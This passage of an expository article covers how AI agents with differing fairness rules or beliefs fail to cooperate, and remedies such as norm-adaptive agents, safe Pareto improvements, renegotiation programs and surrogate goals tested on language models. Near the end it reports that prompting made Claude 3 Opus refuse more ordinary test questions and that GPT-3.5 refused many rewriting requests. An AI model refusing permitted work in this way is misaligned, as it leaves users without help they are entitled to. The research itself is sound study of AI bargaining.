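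Without money, ROSE uses the invented currency described above and may select several points. Diffractor draws a frontier with three. Each is at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who gets its favourite deal, but the parties rank them differently. There is also no proof that such a point exists in every game, because the general theorem Diffractor proved for rules of this kind does not cover ROSE. The suggested remedy for having several points is to bargain again over which to choose, with a new disagreement point that gives each party what it would get from the point it likes least. Each round should leave less to argue about, but Diffractor has not proved that it does.

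## What happens when owners build in different rules?

Reasonable arguments support all of these rules, so two owners who never consult each other may well choose different ones. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues presented an early test of this situation at two workshops. They trained agents separately, some with the same welfare function and some with different ones, and then paired them.

### Four games and two ways of learning

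Two of the games in the test are social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, and two are bargaining problems.

| Game | More than one cooperative outcome? | Reason to defect? |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma** | No | Yes |
| **Coin Game** | No | Yes |
| **Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky** | Yes | No |
| **Asymmetric Coin Game** | Yes | Yes |

In the last game, described earlier, two agents must step onto a Cooperation coin together, and one of them benefits more from it. Each agent can also act alone to collect a Disagreement coin of its own colour.

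Some agents learned with LOLA, in which each agent pursues its own reward but accounts for how its learning will influence its partner's. LOLA has no built-in welfare function, so a pair settles on whichever outcome its training happens to reach. Other agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which punishes a partner that gains too much from unexpected moves. Stastny and colleagues trained one version of these agents to maximise the sum of the payoffs and another to maximise an *inequity-averse* function, which is the sum minus a penalty for any gap between the two agents' recent rewards.

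In a single round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, B gives payoffs of (4, 1) and S gives (2, 2). B has the higher sum, 5 compared with 4. An inequity-averse function subtracts β for each unit of the gap between the two payoffs, so B scores 5 − 3β and S still scores 4. This function therefore selects S whenever β is above one third.

The researchers then compared *self-play*, in which an agent meets the partner it trained with, and *cross-play*, in which it meets a partner from a separate training run. Cross-play partners could have the same welfare function or different ones. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, so the researchers sorted them by the function that their self-play outcome came closest to maximising.

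### Measuring success without taking sides

The researchers needed a single measure of success to compare the games. The sum of the agents' payoffs would count perfect coordination on S as a partial failure, and an inequity-averse measure would do the same for coordination on B. Either measure would assume an answer to the question on which the agents disagreed.

Stastny and colleagues instead scored each result by every welfare function used in that game and kept the highest score. For a welfare function *w*, the score is

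(*w*(result) − *w*(failure)) / (*w*(best possible) − *w*(failure)),

where "failure" is what the agents get if cooperation breaks down. The table applies this to asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with β = 1.

| Result | Score by the sum | Score by the inequity-averse function | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both play B** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Both play S** | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mismatch** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

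Agents get the maximum score if their outcome is the best possible under at least one of the functions. The score measures how much value the agents wasted, but not which principal got the better deal.

### What the agents did

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, some pairs of LOLA agents learned to play B and others learned S, so agents from different pairs failed to match even though no one had given them different rules.

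Some of the researchers' choices probably made the contrast sharper. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, agents trained on the sum sometimes learned to play S, and the researchers discarded them. Those agents would have matched partners trained to avoid inequality, so keeping them would have made different welfare functions look less harmful. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned fairly equal outcomes. The researchers labelled the ones slightly closer to the largest sum "utilitarian", but agents with different labels did about as well together as agents with the same label. The evidence of a severe clash in that game therefore comes from the tit-for-tat agents.

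### How a fair partner can look like a defector

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a tit-for-tat row agent trained to maximize the sum of both players' payoffs expects its partner to play B and get 1. If the partner plays S instead, the partner gets 0. The row agent can respond only by punishing, and it punishes only when the partner gains from the switch, so it keeps playing B and the two never match.

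In the asymmetric Coin Game, by contrast, an agent trained to maximize the sum of both agents' rewards may punish a partner that takes its own coin only to narrow the gap between their rewards. Suppose the Cooperation coin is worth 3 to the red agent and 1 to the blue agent, and blue's Disagreement coin is worth 2 to blue. Each time blue takes its own coin, red calculates that blue has gained 1 by departing from the plan. Once these gains exceed red's threshold, red switches to a policy that tries to minimize blue's reward. Blue was following an impartial rule, but perfect punishment in this game leaves both agents with nothing.

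The result depended a lot on which agent had which rule. When the first agent maximised the sum and the second was inequity-averse, they scored 0.12. When they swapped rules, they scored 0.92. The second agent presumably benefited less from the Cooperation coin. In the low-scoring pair, it took extra coins that the first agent's rule did not allow. After the swap, the first agent would have tolerated this, but the second no longer took extra coins. Different rules are evidently harmless in this game unless an agent claims more than its partner's rule allows. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, being too generous also fails, because the agents mismatch if each chooses the other's favourite.

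*Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a related mistake. Agents that dislike unequal rewards may penalise a partner that is cooperating fully but earns more because of its role. An agent with low rewards may also defect to narrow the gap. The paper proposes measuring each agent's reward on its own scale, from what it gets when everyone defects to what it gets when everyone cooperates. If one agent's reward can rise from 1 to 3 and the other's from 1 to 9, full cooperation counts as 100% for both, and the raw gap of 6 no longer matters. This would prevent some penalties against cooperative partners, but only between agents that agree to compare rewards this way rather than by the raw gap.

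Milder punishment would make such mistakes less harmful. Baumann suggests that an agent estimate how cooperative its partner is on a scale from 0 to 1 and roughly match that level. The agent can base this estimate on its partner's actions or its own rewards. If blue took its own coin only occasionally, red might then cooperate slightly less instead of trying to reduce blue's reward to zero. Baumann did not test this experimentally, and the estimate could still be wrong if the agents understand the game differently.

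### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues' own remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. They gave approximate Markov tit-for-tat a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. The agent then works as follows:

1. It picks a welfare function from its list, either at random or in order of preference, and starts cooperating according to that function.
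2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its list and does not punish.
3. If the partner is defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

The order matters, because checking for disagreement first prevents the agent from punishing a partner just for having another idea of fairness.

If both agents accept the same two rules and each picks one at random every time, they have an even chance of matching, so they need two attempts on average. With ten shared rules, they would need ten. If each had ten rules but they shared only one, both would pick it once in every hundred attempts on average. So agents with long lists would do better to favour the rules their partners are likely to use, as Stastny and colleagues recommend.

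In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two lists shared no rule. The table shows the normalised scores in the asymmetric Coin Game, with the worst pair first.

| | Second agent accepts only the inequity-averse rule | Second agent accepts both rules |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts only the sum** | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent accepts both rules** | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One flexible agent was enough to remove most of the loss. The score of 0.69 is lower than the others, perhaps because the second agent sometimes began with the inequity-averse rule and the first agent punished it before it could switch.

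These agents relied heavily on their designers, who wrote the lists and programmed the procedure for switching. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could discuss the principles behind the rules and settle on one themselves. There is some evidence that agents can learn to give way without such a procedure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes research from 2020 in which learning agents switched between conventions when coordination required it, even if this set back their own objectives.

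### Why flexibility invites exploitation

An agent that accepts both rules will end up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts nothing else. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the row principal prefers the sum, which selects B, and the column principal prefers the inequity-averse rule, which selects S. Each can deploy a flexible agent that accepts both rules or a rigid one that accepts only its favourite. Ignoring the first few mismatches, their average payoffs are:

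| | Column agent is flexible | Column agent is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row agent is rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on B or S, which gives the averages in the first cell. The choice between a flexible and a rigid agent is a game of Chicken, because each principal does best with a rigid agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. The principals' conflict over B and S therefore becomes a conflict over whose agent will be flexible.

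Stastny and colleagues point out that adding rules to an agent's list can benefit both principals and need not harm either. That is true if the other agent is rigid, because two rigid agents would be mismatched. But if the column agent is already flexible, making the row agent flexible too lowers the row principal's payoff from 4 to 3. In this game, each principal should choose a flexible agent only if it thinks the probability that the other's agent is rigid is more than one third.

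Partial flexibility leads to the same conflict. If the row agent picks its favourite rule 90% of the time and the column agent picks at random, they still match on half of their attempts, but 90% of those matches are on B. The column agent's owner could respond by making its agent pick its own favourite 90% of the time too. The agents would then match on only 18% of attempts and need between five and six attempts on average.

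Stastny and colleagues show that cleverer strategies cannot avoid this trade-off. Suppose the row agent plays its part of an equilibrium worth (4, 1) while the column agent plays its part of one worth (2, 2). The row agent can't get more than 2, because then a row agent in the second equilibrium would gain by switching to the same strategy, and in an equilibrium no agent can gain by switching. By the same reasoning, the column agent can't get more than 1. Even if they can communicate, the pair can therefore do no better than (2, 1), the payoff from the wasteful three-round cycle described earlier.

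If the column agent let its partner get more than 2, it would no longer enforce the (2, 2) equilibrium, and the row principal could profit by refusing to play S. Any agent that gets closer to the Pareto frontier with partners that follow other rules can be exploited in this way. Unforgiving agents can do much worse than (2, 1), because each may treat the other as a defector and punish it forever.

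The owners could try to agree on how flexible their agents should be. Stastny and colleagues call such an agreement a *higher-order norm*, since it governs how agents choose between norms. But owners can disagree about higher-order norms too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) instead studies agents that renegotiate after a failure.

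### Clashing norms since 2021

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict between three language-model agents planning a cultural festival. One wanted a large performance at midday, another required complete silence at midday and bare feet in sacred areas, and the third insisted on shoes. After each of ten rounds, a fourth agent summarised their positions and rated their agreement from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as success.

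In two of the three runs, the rating never reached 8 and mostly stayed near 5. In one run, the first agent offered to move the performance to 11 o'clock, but the talks stalled because the second agent treated silence as a spiritual necessity. When the researchers told the summarising agent to also propose compromises, the ratings in all three runs rose quickly and settled between 9 and 10. One proposal was to replace the shoe requirement with safe flooring. At first, the agents shared no acceptable plan, so the summarising agent helped by inventing new ones.

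This evidence is promising but weak. The experiment had only three runs with mediation and three without, and the agent that proposed the compromises also rated how well they worked. Separate owners would also have to agree on a mediator, and whoever wrote its instructions could influence which compromises it proposed.

Agents can also look for a rule that others already follow. *Normative Modules* (2024) placed language-model agents in a fruit-harvesting game with several institutions that classified behaviour as acceptable or not. Agents with a module for learning norms worked out more quickly which institution the rest of the group obeyed, and fitted in better with the group's behaviour. This should help a newcomer join an established market, but it would not help two agents that meet outside any group, or a group that has not settled on an institution.

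Owners can also end up with different rules without choosing them. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, told language models that they were one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and asked either whether their share was acceptable or whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. The researchers examined the reasoning of three models. When these models could see everyone's share, they mostly considered proportional shares or envy when asked about acceptability, but their own gain when asked about swapping. Two owners might therefore give the same model different standards just by wording their instructions differently.

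Owners also can't be sure that an agent will follow a rule they give it. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, told models such as GPT-4o to care about a particular kind of fairness, but the models did not consistently apply it. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, found the same problem when they gave agents texts on an ethical framework and had them negotiate over scarce hospital resources. Some of these agents faced a partner that favoured certain demographic groups, and they made its proposals less biased but didn't fully convert it. Both studies used older models, so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

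An owner that tests an agent only against copies of itself will probably underestimate how often the agent will clash with others. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When any of them met a small model that tended to defect, both ended up defecting. Pairs that included the small model also failed to take turns in Bach or Stravinsky. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that two copies of one model disagreed less often than two different models. However, the share of disagreements about strategy or how to describe the task, rather than about facts, was the same for both kinds of pair.

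### When agents disagree about the facts

Two agents with the same idea of fairness can still fail to cooperate if they have different beliefs, as in the earlier example of a threat that might be a bluff. Suppose this time that the target loses 4 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should then give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be real.

A committed threatener makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in, so the result also depends on what the threatener assumes about the target's estimate.

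| What the threatener assumes the target's estimate is | The target's actual estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | The target gives in and loses 4 |
| 60% | 30% | The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat |
| 30% | 30% | The threatener makes no threat |
| 30% | 60% | The threatener makes no threat, although it would have worked |

In the second row, the target may be right to refuse. If 30% of threateners are committed, it loses 3 on average by refusing and 4 by giving in. But it loses 10 whenever it refuses a committed threatener. More accurate beliefs on one side are therefore not enough to prevent this loss, because the threatener must also know what the target believes.

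This is the prior selection problem mentioned earlier. It is hard to avoid because many starting beliefs may be reasonable, especially about something that other agents have reason to hide. In a neural network, a belief may also be a complicated by-product of training that nobody chose. The agents might not even agree about which game they are playing. For example, one could see a sale as a single encounter while the other sees it as the start of a long relationship.

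Language models can hold incompatible beliefs. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of winning a debate. In 61.7% of 240 debates, both sides' final estimates were above 50%. When a model debated a copy of itself, both final estimates were above 75% in 35% of debates. That never happened when the researchers reminded the model that each side had an even chance. A shared starting point can evidently prevent the most extreme disagreements, though few real negotiations have such an obvious one.

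### Agreeing on how to form estimates

Greater openness could help, as Baumann suggests. If the target could inspect the threatener, it would no longer have to guess whether the threatener was committed. But openness could also encourage threats. An agent that could prove its commitment could demand anything worth less than 10 to the target, so its owner would have more reason to build in the commitment.

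The agents could instead report their estimates and use the average, but each would have a reason to lie. If the threatener honestly reports 60% and the target honestly reports 30%, the average is 45%, so the target should give in. By reporting 10% instead, the target could lower the average to 35% and make the threat useless. The threatener could then raise its own report. If both exaggerated as much as possible, the threatener would report 100% and the target 0%, so the average would be 50% whatever the evidence, and the target would always give in.

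A more promising remedy is for the principals to agree in advance on how their agents will turn evidence into a shared estimate. They choose a formula that measures how badly an estimate fits the evidence both agents have seen, and both agents adopt the estimate that fits best. Suppose both know of 20 earlier cases in which a target refused, and the threatener carried out the threat in 7 of them. If the formula is the average squared error, the best estimate is 7/20, or 35%. The threatener knows the target will refuse, so it makes no threat. The principals don't have to agree on everything else about their agents, and they could reserve the method for the highest-stakes encounters.

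Neither agent can change this estimate by lying about its beliefs, but a threatener could still raise it by carrying out two more threats in minor disputes, where following through does it little harm. The record would then be 9 out of 22, or 41%, which is just enough to make the target give in. The principals could count only disputes with similar stakes, but there may be very few. The method also ignores anything that only one agent knows, which may be the most important evidence.

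Principals may also disagree about which method to use. A cautious statistician who thinks 20 cases are too few might start as if there had already been 10 real threats and 10 bluffs. The estimate would then be 17/40, or 42.5%, and the target would give in. Both methods are defensible, but a principal that expects to make threats will prefer the method with the higher estimate, and one that expects to receive them will prefer the other. They are more likely to agree if they choose a method before either knows which side it will be on.

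## Can agents limit the damage without agreeing on a rule?

Owners who cannot agree on the best outcome may still agree to make a failed negotiation less harmful. Suppose two countries are about to go to war over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery for it, in which each country's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. Neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair border, and neither loses bargaining strength. If they agree on those probabilities, both are better off because they avoid the destruction of war.

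A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Most deals don't meet this standard. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin in Chicken to decide who gives way. A player that expected the other to give way would be worse off with the coin, and any player could claim to have expected this. With a safe Pareto improvement, the players don't need to settle what would have happened without it, because no one is worse off in any case.

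### Giving delegates different instructions

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). In their setting, principals leave a game to their agents and cannot say how likely the agents are to play it in any particular way. But the principals can jointly change the agents' instructions by ruling out some actions and telling the agents to act on payoffs that differ from the principals' own.

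Suppose two companies' agents argue over a patent. Each agent can hold out or give way, and can also prepare a lawsuit in case the talks fail.

| | Both prepare a lawsuit | Neither prepares a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold out** | −5, −5 | −1, −1 |
| **Only the first holds out** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second holds out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both give way** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one agent prepares, its company gets 5 and the other gets −8. Preparing is therefore better whatever the other agent does, and by default both prepare. The companies could forbid both agents to prepare, and tell them to bargain as if each company would still lose 5 when both hold out. The agents would face the same choice as before, so they should hold out just as often, but each company would lose only 1 when both do. If the agents acted on the true loss, they might hold out more often, and the improvement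 would no longer be safe.

The argument assumes that agents ignore options that are worse whatever the others do, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The second assumption may not hold for language models, which reasoned differently about the pirates' treasure when researchers reworded the question. Each company must also be able to check that the other's agent acts on the altered payoffs.

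### Playing with tokens first

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, propose commitments that outsiders can check afterwards without looking inside an agent. In their example, two countries dispute part of a seaway opened by melting ice. By default, each claims that part by sending its navy or making a diplomatic announcement. Before acting, they could play a *token game*. Each privately writes down "navy" or "announcement". They then reveal what they wrote and carry out the plan they agreed in advance for that combination.

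| What the countries choose | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with tokens | The agreed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both announcement** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 40% chance for each country to take the whole seaway, 20% chance that both make announcements |
| **Only the first navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | The first takes the whole seaway with probability 2/3, otherwise the second does |
| **Both navy** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | A fair coin decides between a naval clash and two announcements |

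Taking the whole seaway is worth 8 to the country that takes it and −1 to the other. This has the largest total, but the countries cannot reach it by default because each would do better by claiming less. Every token payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2, so the token game has the same structure as the original and the countries should play it the same way. Whatever they would have done, neither ends up worse off. (The paper lists −5.5 for two navies, but its own formula gives −4.)

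Sauerberg and Oesterheld later added payments, including payments to outsiders. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −9, both swerving gives each 3, and if only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players choose tokens, but both always actually swerve. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the token outcome would have given it. After a token crash, each must end up with −9 instead of 3, so together they owe 24 to an outsider, who bought the right to this money in advance.

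If each player has a one in six chance of choosing to crash, as in the equilibrium where players randomise, the outsider should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. The players keep this payment whatever happens, which raises their expected total from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows. They must not see the price until they have played, because they could infer from a high price that the outsider expects a crash.

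### Two reasonable programs that clash

In these schemes, the principals agree on the new arrangement together. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether each principal would choose such an arrangement independently, given its beliefs about the others. They study *program games*, in which each principal submits a computer program that reads the other's program before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program could cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. Two principals that submit this program cooperate even if they interact only once, and neither can gain by switching to a different program.

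Agents that read each other's code still have a bargaining problem to settle. In the Scheduling Game, two assistants with different principals must choose the same meeting time.

| What the assistants choose | Principal 1's payoff | Principal 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

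Principal 1 might submit a *firm* program, "always choose slot 1", or a *flexible* one, "choose slot 2 if the other program always chooses slot 2; otherwise choose slot 1". Principal 2 has the same two options with the slots swapped. The flexible program is a sensible choice because it gives up its owner's preferred slot only when the other program would never choose that slot.

Suppose principal 1 believes principal 2's program is flexible with probability *r* and otherwise firm. A firm program gives principal 1 an expected payoff of 3*r*. A program that always chooses slot 2 gets 1 against either opponent, so the firm program is better if *r* is above one third. If principal 2 reasons the same way, both submit firm programs. One program chooses slot 1 and the other slot 2, so both principals get nothing, even though each made its best choice given its belief and neither belief was unreasonable.

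### The renegotiation program, line by line

DiGiovanni and colleagues' remedy is a *renegotiation program*. Its owner supplies a default program, such as the firm one, and a *renegotiation function*, which takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both principals. The program then runs as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and stop.
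2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both principals' renegotiation functions to that result.
4. If both functions return the same outcome, play this side's part of it.
5. If they return different outcomes, play this side's part of the original result.

Suppose both principals use firm defaults and a function that replaces any mismatch with slot 3. Each program recognises the other as a renegotiation program. The defaults would choose slots 1 and 2, so both functions replace this mismatch with slot 3, and each principal gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If principal 2's default had given way, the defaults would have matched on slot 1 and the functions would have left that result unchanged. Principal 1 would still have got a payoff of 3.

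A principal can reason that it has nothing to lose by submitting a renegotiation program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different outcome, the principal's program plays as its default would. If the proposals match, the result is at least as good for the principal as the one the defaults would have produced. This reasoning assumes that the other program doesn't treat a renegotiation program worse than it would treat the default alone.

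### How far each party is willing to go

The principals could still propose different replacements for a mismatch. If principal 1's function returned slot 1 and principal 2's returned slot 2, they would still disagree. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a *set* of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for both principals.

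Suppose principal 1 accepts slot 1, worth (3, 1), and everything that gives neither principal more than that. Principal 2 does the same with slot 2, worth (1, 3). The best outcome they both accept is slot 3, worth (1, 1). If principal 2 had also accepted slot 1, principal 1 could still have got 3, so principal 1 lost nothing by being willing to settle for slot 3.

The main theorem generalises this using the *Pareto meet minimum*, which lists each party's payoff in the efficient outcome that party likes least. Under certain beliefs, each party expects to do no worse with a program that is willing to renegotiate at least up to these payoffs than with any program that isn't. If all the parties submit such programs, each is guaranteed at least its payoff in the list. The Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1) in the Scheduling Game and (2, 1) in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where it matches the payoffs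 of the wasteful three-round cycle described earlier.

For this to work, a program's set must depend on the other program. Suppose the two original sets would lead to payoffs of (2, 0.8). If principal 1 always accepted (1, 1) as well, the selection rule might pick that instead, and principal 1 would get 1 rather than 2. Principal 1 should therefore add only outcomes that are at least as good for it as the original result. The theorem also assumes that a principal chooses the more accommodating program when it expects to do equally well with either.

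The guarantee is most useful when conflict is worse than surrender. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war in which each loses 50. Each country's least preferred efficient outcome is the one where the other gets everything, so the guarantee is zero. This rules out war, but either country could still end up with no land. The guarantee adds nothing in an ordinary sale. The seller whose lowest acceptable price is $30 gains nothing by selling at that price, just as it would gain nothing if the talks failed.

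### Why the guarantee stops there

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents able to renegotiate may not reach the Pareto frontier, even after many rounds. In the Scheduling Game with a shared coin, the payoffs on the frontier add up to 4. Suppose principal 1 expects principal 2 to accept anything that gives principal 1 up to 2.9. Principal 1 then has no reason to accept outcomes that give principal 2 more than 1.1. If principal 2 has the mirror-image belief, the best outcome that both have reason to accept is (1.1, 1.1), with a total of only 2.2.

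More rounds do not help, because each principal can spread its concession of 0.1 over all of them while it waits for the other to make a large one. Both improve their payoffs in every round but still finish barely above the guarantee. Each principal's belief that the other will make a large concession is mistaken but not absurd, since the same kind of optimism led both to submit firm programs.

### Would the other side punish renegotiation?

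The theorem depends on each party being confident that the other won't bargain harder against a program that is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a party would have no reason to bargain harder, because the fallback never gives it more than it could get by conceding completely.

But a fallback also removes the penalty for holding out. Suppose principal 1's default always chooses slot 1, and principal 2 can either concede, which gives it 1, or insist on slot 2. Without renegotiation, insisting gives principal 2 nothing, so it would concede if it knew principal 1 was firm. If a clash leads to slot 3 instead, insisting also gives principal 2 1. It then loses nothing by insisting, and would gain 2 if principal 1 turned out to be flexible. If principal 2 does insist, principal 1 gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get without renegotiation.

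The published version of the set-based program has this weakness. DiGiovanni acknowledges in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that it offers the fallback to any program of the same type, however aggressively that program bargains. The obvious fix is to offer the fallback only to a partner that demands no more than it would from an opponent that won't renegotiate. A partner that raised its demands would then lose the fallback that made raising them safe. DiGiovanni expects this to work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

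The repair requires each program to check what the other would have done in a different situation. That is possible with short programs that halt and follow a known template. It is much harder with a neural network, whose code does not show how it will behave in every negotiation. An agent might also prefer not to examine its partner closely, in case a clever partner exploits what it looks for. It might then use a crude test, such as whether the partner renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against every partner that does. In that case, the confidence the theorem requires would be misplaced.

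The theorem also assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, can rely on the submitted programs, and know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni believes the main argument still holds if one party commits first, but the published proof does not cover this case. Conditional commitments can also take forms other than readable AI code. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, and national climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones.

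### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others will direct their threats at something the principal doesn't really care about. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems.

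Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent leaves a market. Bob could have built the agent to object just as strongly to Alice burning $100 of her own money. She could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be equally likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob's business would be unharmed.

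In the earlier example, the target refused to give in to a threatened loss of 10 because it thought the threat was only 30% likely to be real, so it lost 3 on average. With a surrogate goal, the agent would still act as if it stood to lose 10, so it would refuse in the same cases, but its principal would lose nothing. An agent that vowed never to give in would also protect its principal if threateners believed the vow, but they would lose their bargaining power. They have less reason to resist a surrogate goal because it leaves that power intact. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong Alice's position is, which he would need to do if he paid her to leave him alone.

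If the agent responds to both threats in the same way, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless one. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the agent slightly more responsive to the surrogate threat, so that Alice can achieve the same effect with slightly fewer resources. She must also believe that the agent has the goal, because if she suspects that it will ignore burnt money, she will threaten the business as before.

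### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers compared four methods:

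- *Prompting*: they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning*: they trained the model further on examples, so that it would answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- *Three steps*: one request asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, a second asked it to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and a third asked it to respond to the rewritten version.
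- *Three steps with a trained translator*: this was the same, except that they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each request starts a new conversation, so the model that makes the decision gets no information that the threat is harmless. That information might make it less likely to give in.

The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. The score for each scenario is the squared difference between how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with the new goal and how often it gave in to the ordinary threat without it. For example, a model that gave in to rumours 40% of the time and to burnt money 50% of the time would score 0.01. A perfect method would score 0. The averages include a correction for the randomness of small samples, and this correction can push an estimate slightly below zero.

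Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. This order held for every model on which the researchers could compare the methods. But the three-step method had fewer side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the models' choices there.

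| Method | Approximate change in choices when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| **Three steps** | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| **Prompting, with written reasoning** | Just over 5 points |
| **Fine-tuning** | About 9 points |
| **Prompting, without written reasoning** | More than 10 points |

A change of 10 points could matter a lot, because an agent that always cares about burning money might waste its owner's resources on preventing it. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Both also barely changed the models' responses to ordinary threats, and neither made the models more likely to give in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

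The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also refused so many translations that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would probably refuse less often and follow the prompt more accurately, so prompting may no longer be so far behind.

The experiment also has limits unrelated to the models' age. Some models originally refused every threat and others gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before there was any sensible behaviour to copy. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own but would have no similar way to counter burnt money. Most importantly, nobody played the threatener, so the experiment shows that a model can treat burnt money much like a damaging rumour, but not that a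 threatener would believe this and choose to burn money.

### Parties may favour different improvements

A game often has more than one safe Pareto improvement, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. To find out how common this is, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player. The table gives the percentage of all games in each category.

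| Method | Some improvement exists | Only one party can gain | Both prefer the same one | They prefer different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New instructions to delegates** | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| **New instructions, with payments** | 12.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| **Token games** | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| **Token games, with payments** | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Payments between the players make improvements far more common in token games, but in most of these cases only one party can gain. The other party loses nothing by agreeing but could refuse unless it gets a share of the gain. Where both can gain, payments make disagreement more likely because the parties can argue over who pays. New instructions without payments almost never cause disagreement, but they are available in only one in 16 games.

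Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these percentages are a better guide to how the methods compare than to how often they would work. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assumed, when valuing each improvement, that every outcome that might occur in the original game was equally likely. Parties with different expectations could disagree more often, and would have a reason to misstate what they expected.

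DiGiovanni and colleagues' acceptance sets solve part of this problem. The parties don't have to choose the same improvement in advance, because their sets will overlap at the Pareto meet minimum or better. They still need a common selection rule, but agreeing on one should be a matter of pure coordination, because a party that dislikes the rule can narrow its set until only one outcome is left to select.

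### Cheaper conflict may encourage higher demands

A safe Pareto improvement guarantees a better result for any given set of original strategies. But owners who know that a clash will do little damage may choose more aggressive original strategies, much as people with insurance may take more risks. This can happen even if a program makes the same demands whether or not it renegotiates, because its owner may have set those demands higher, expecting renegotiation to soften a clash.

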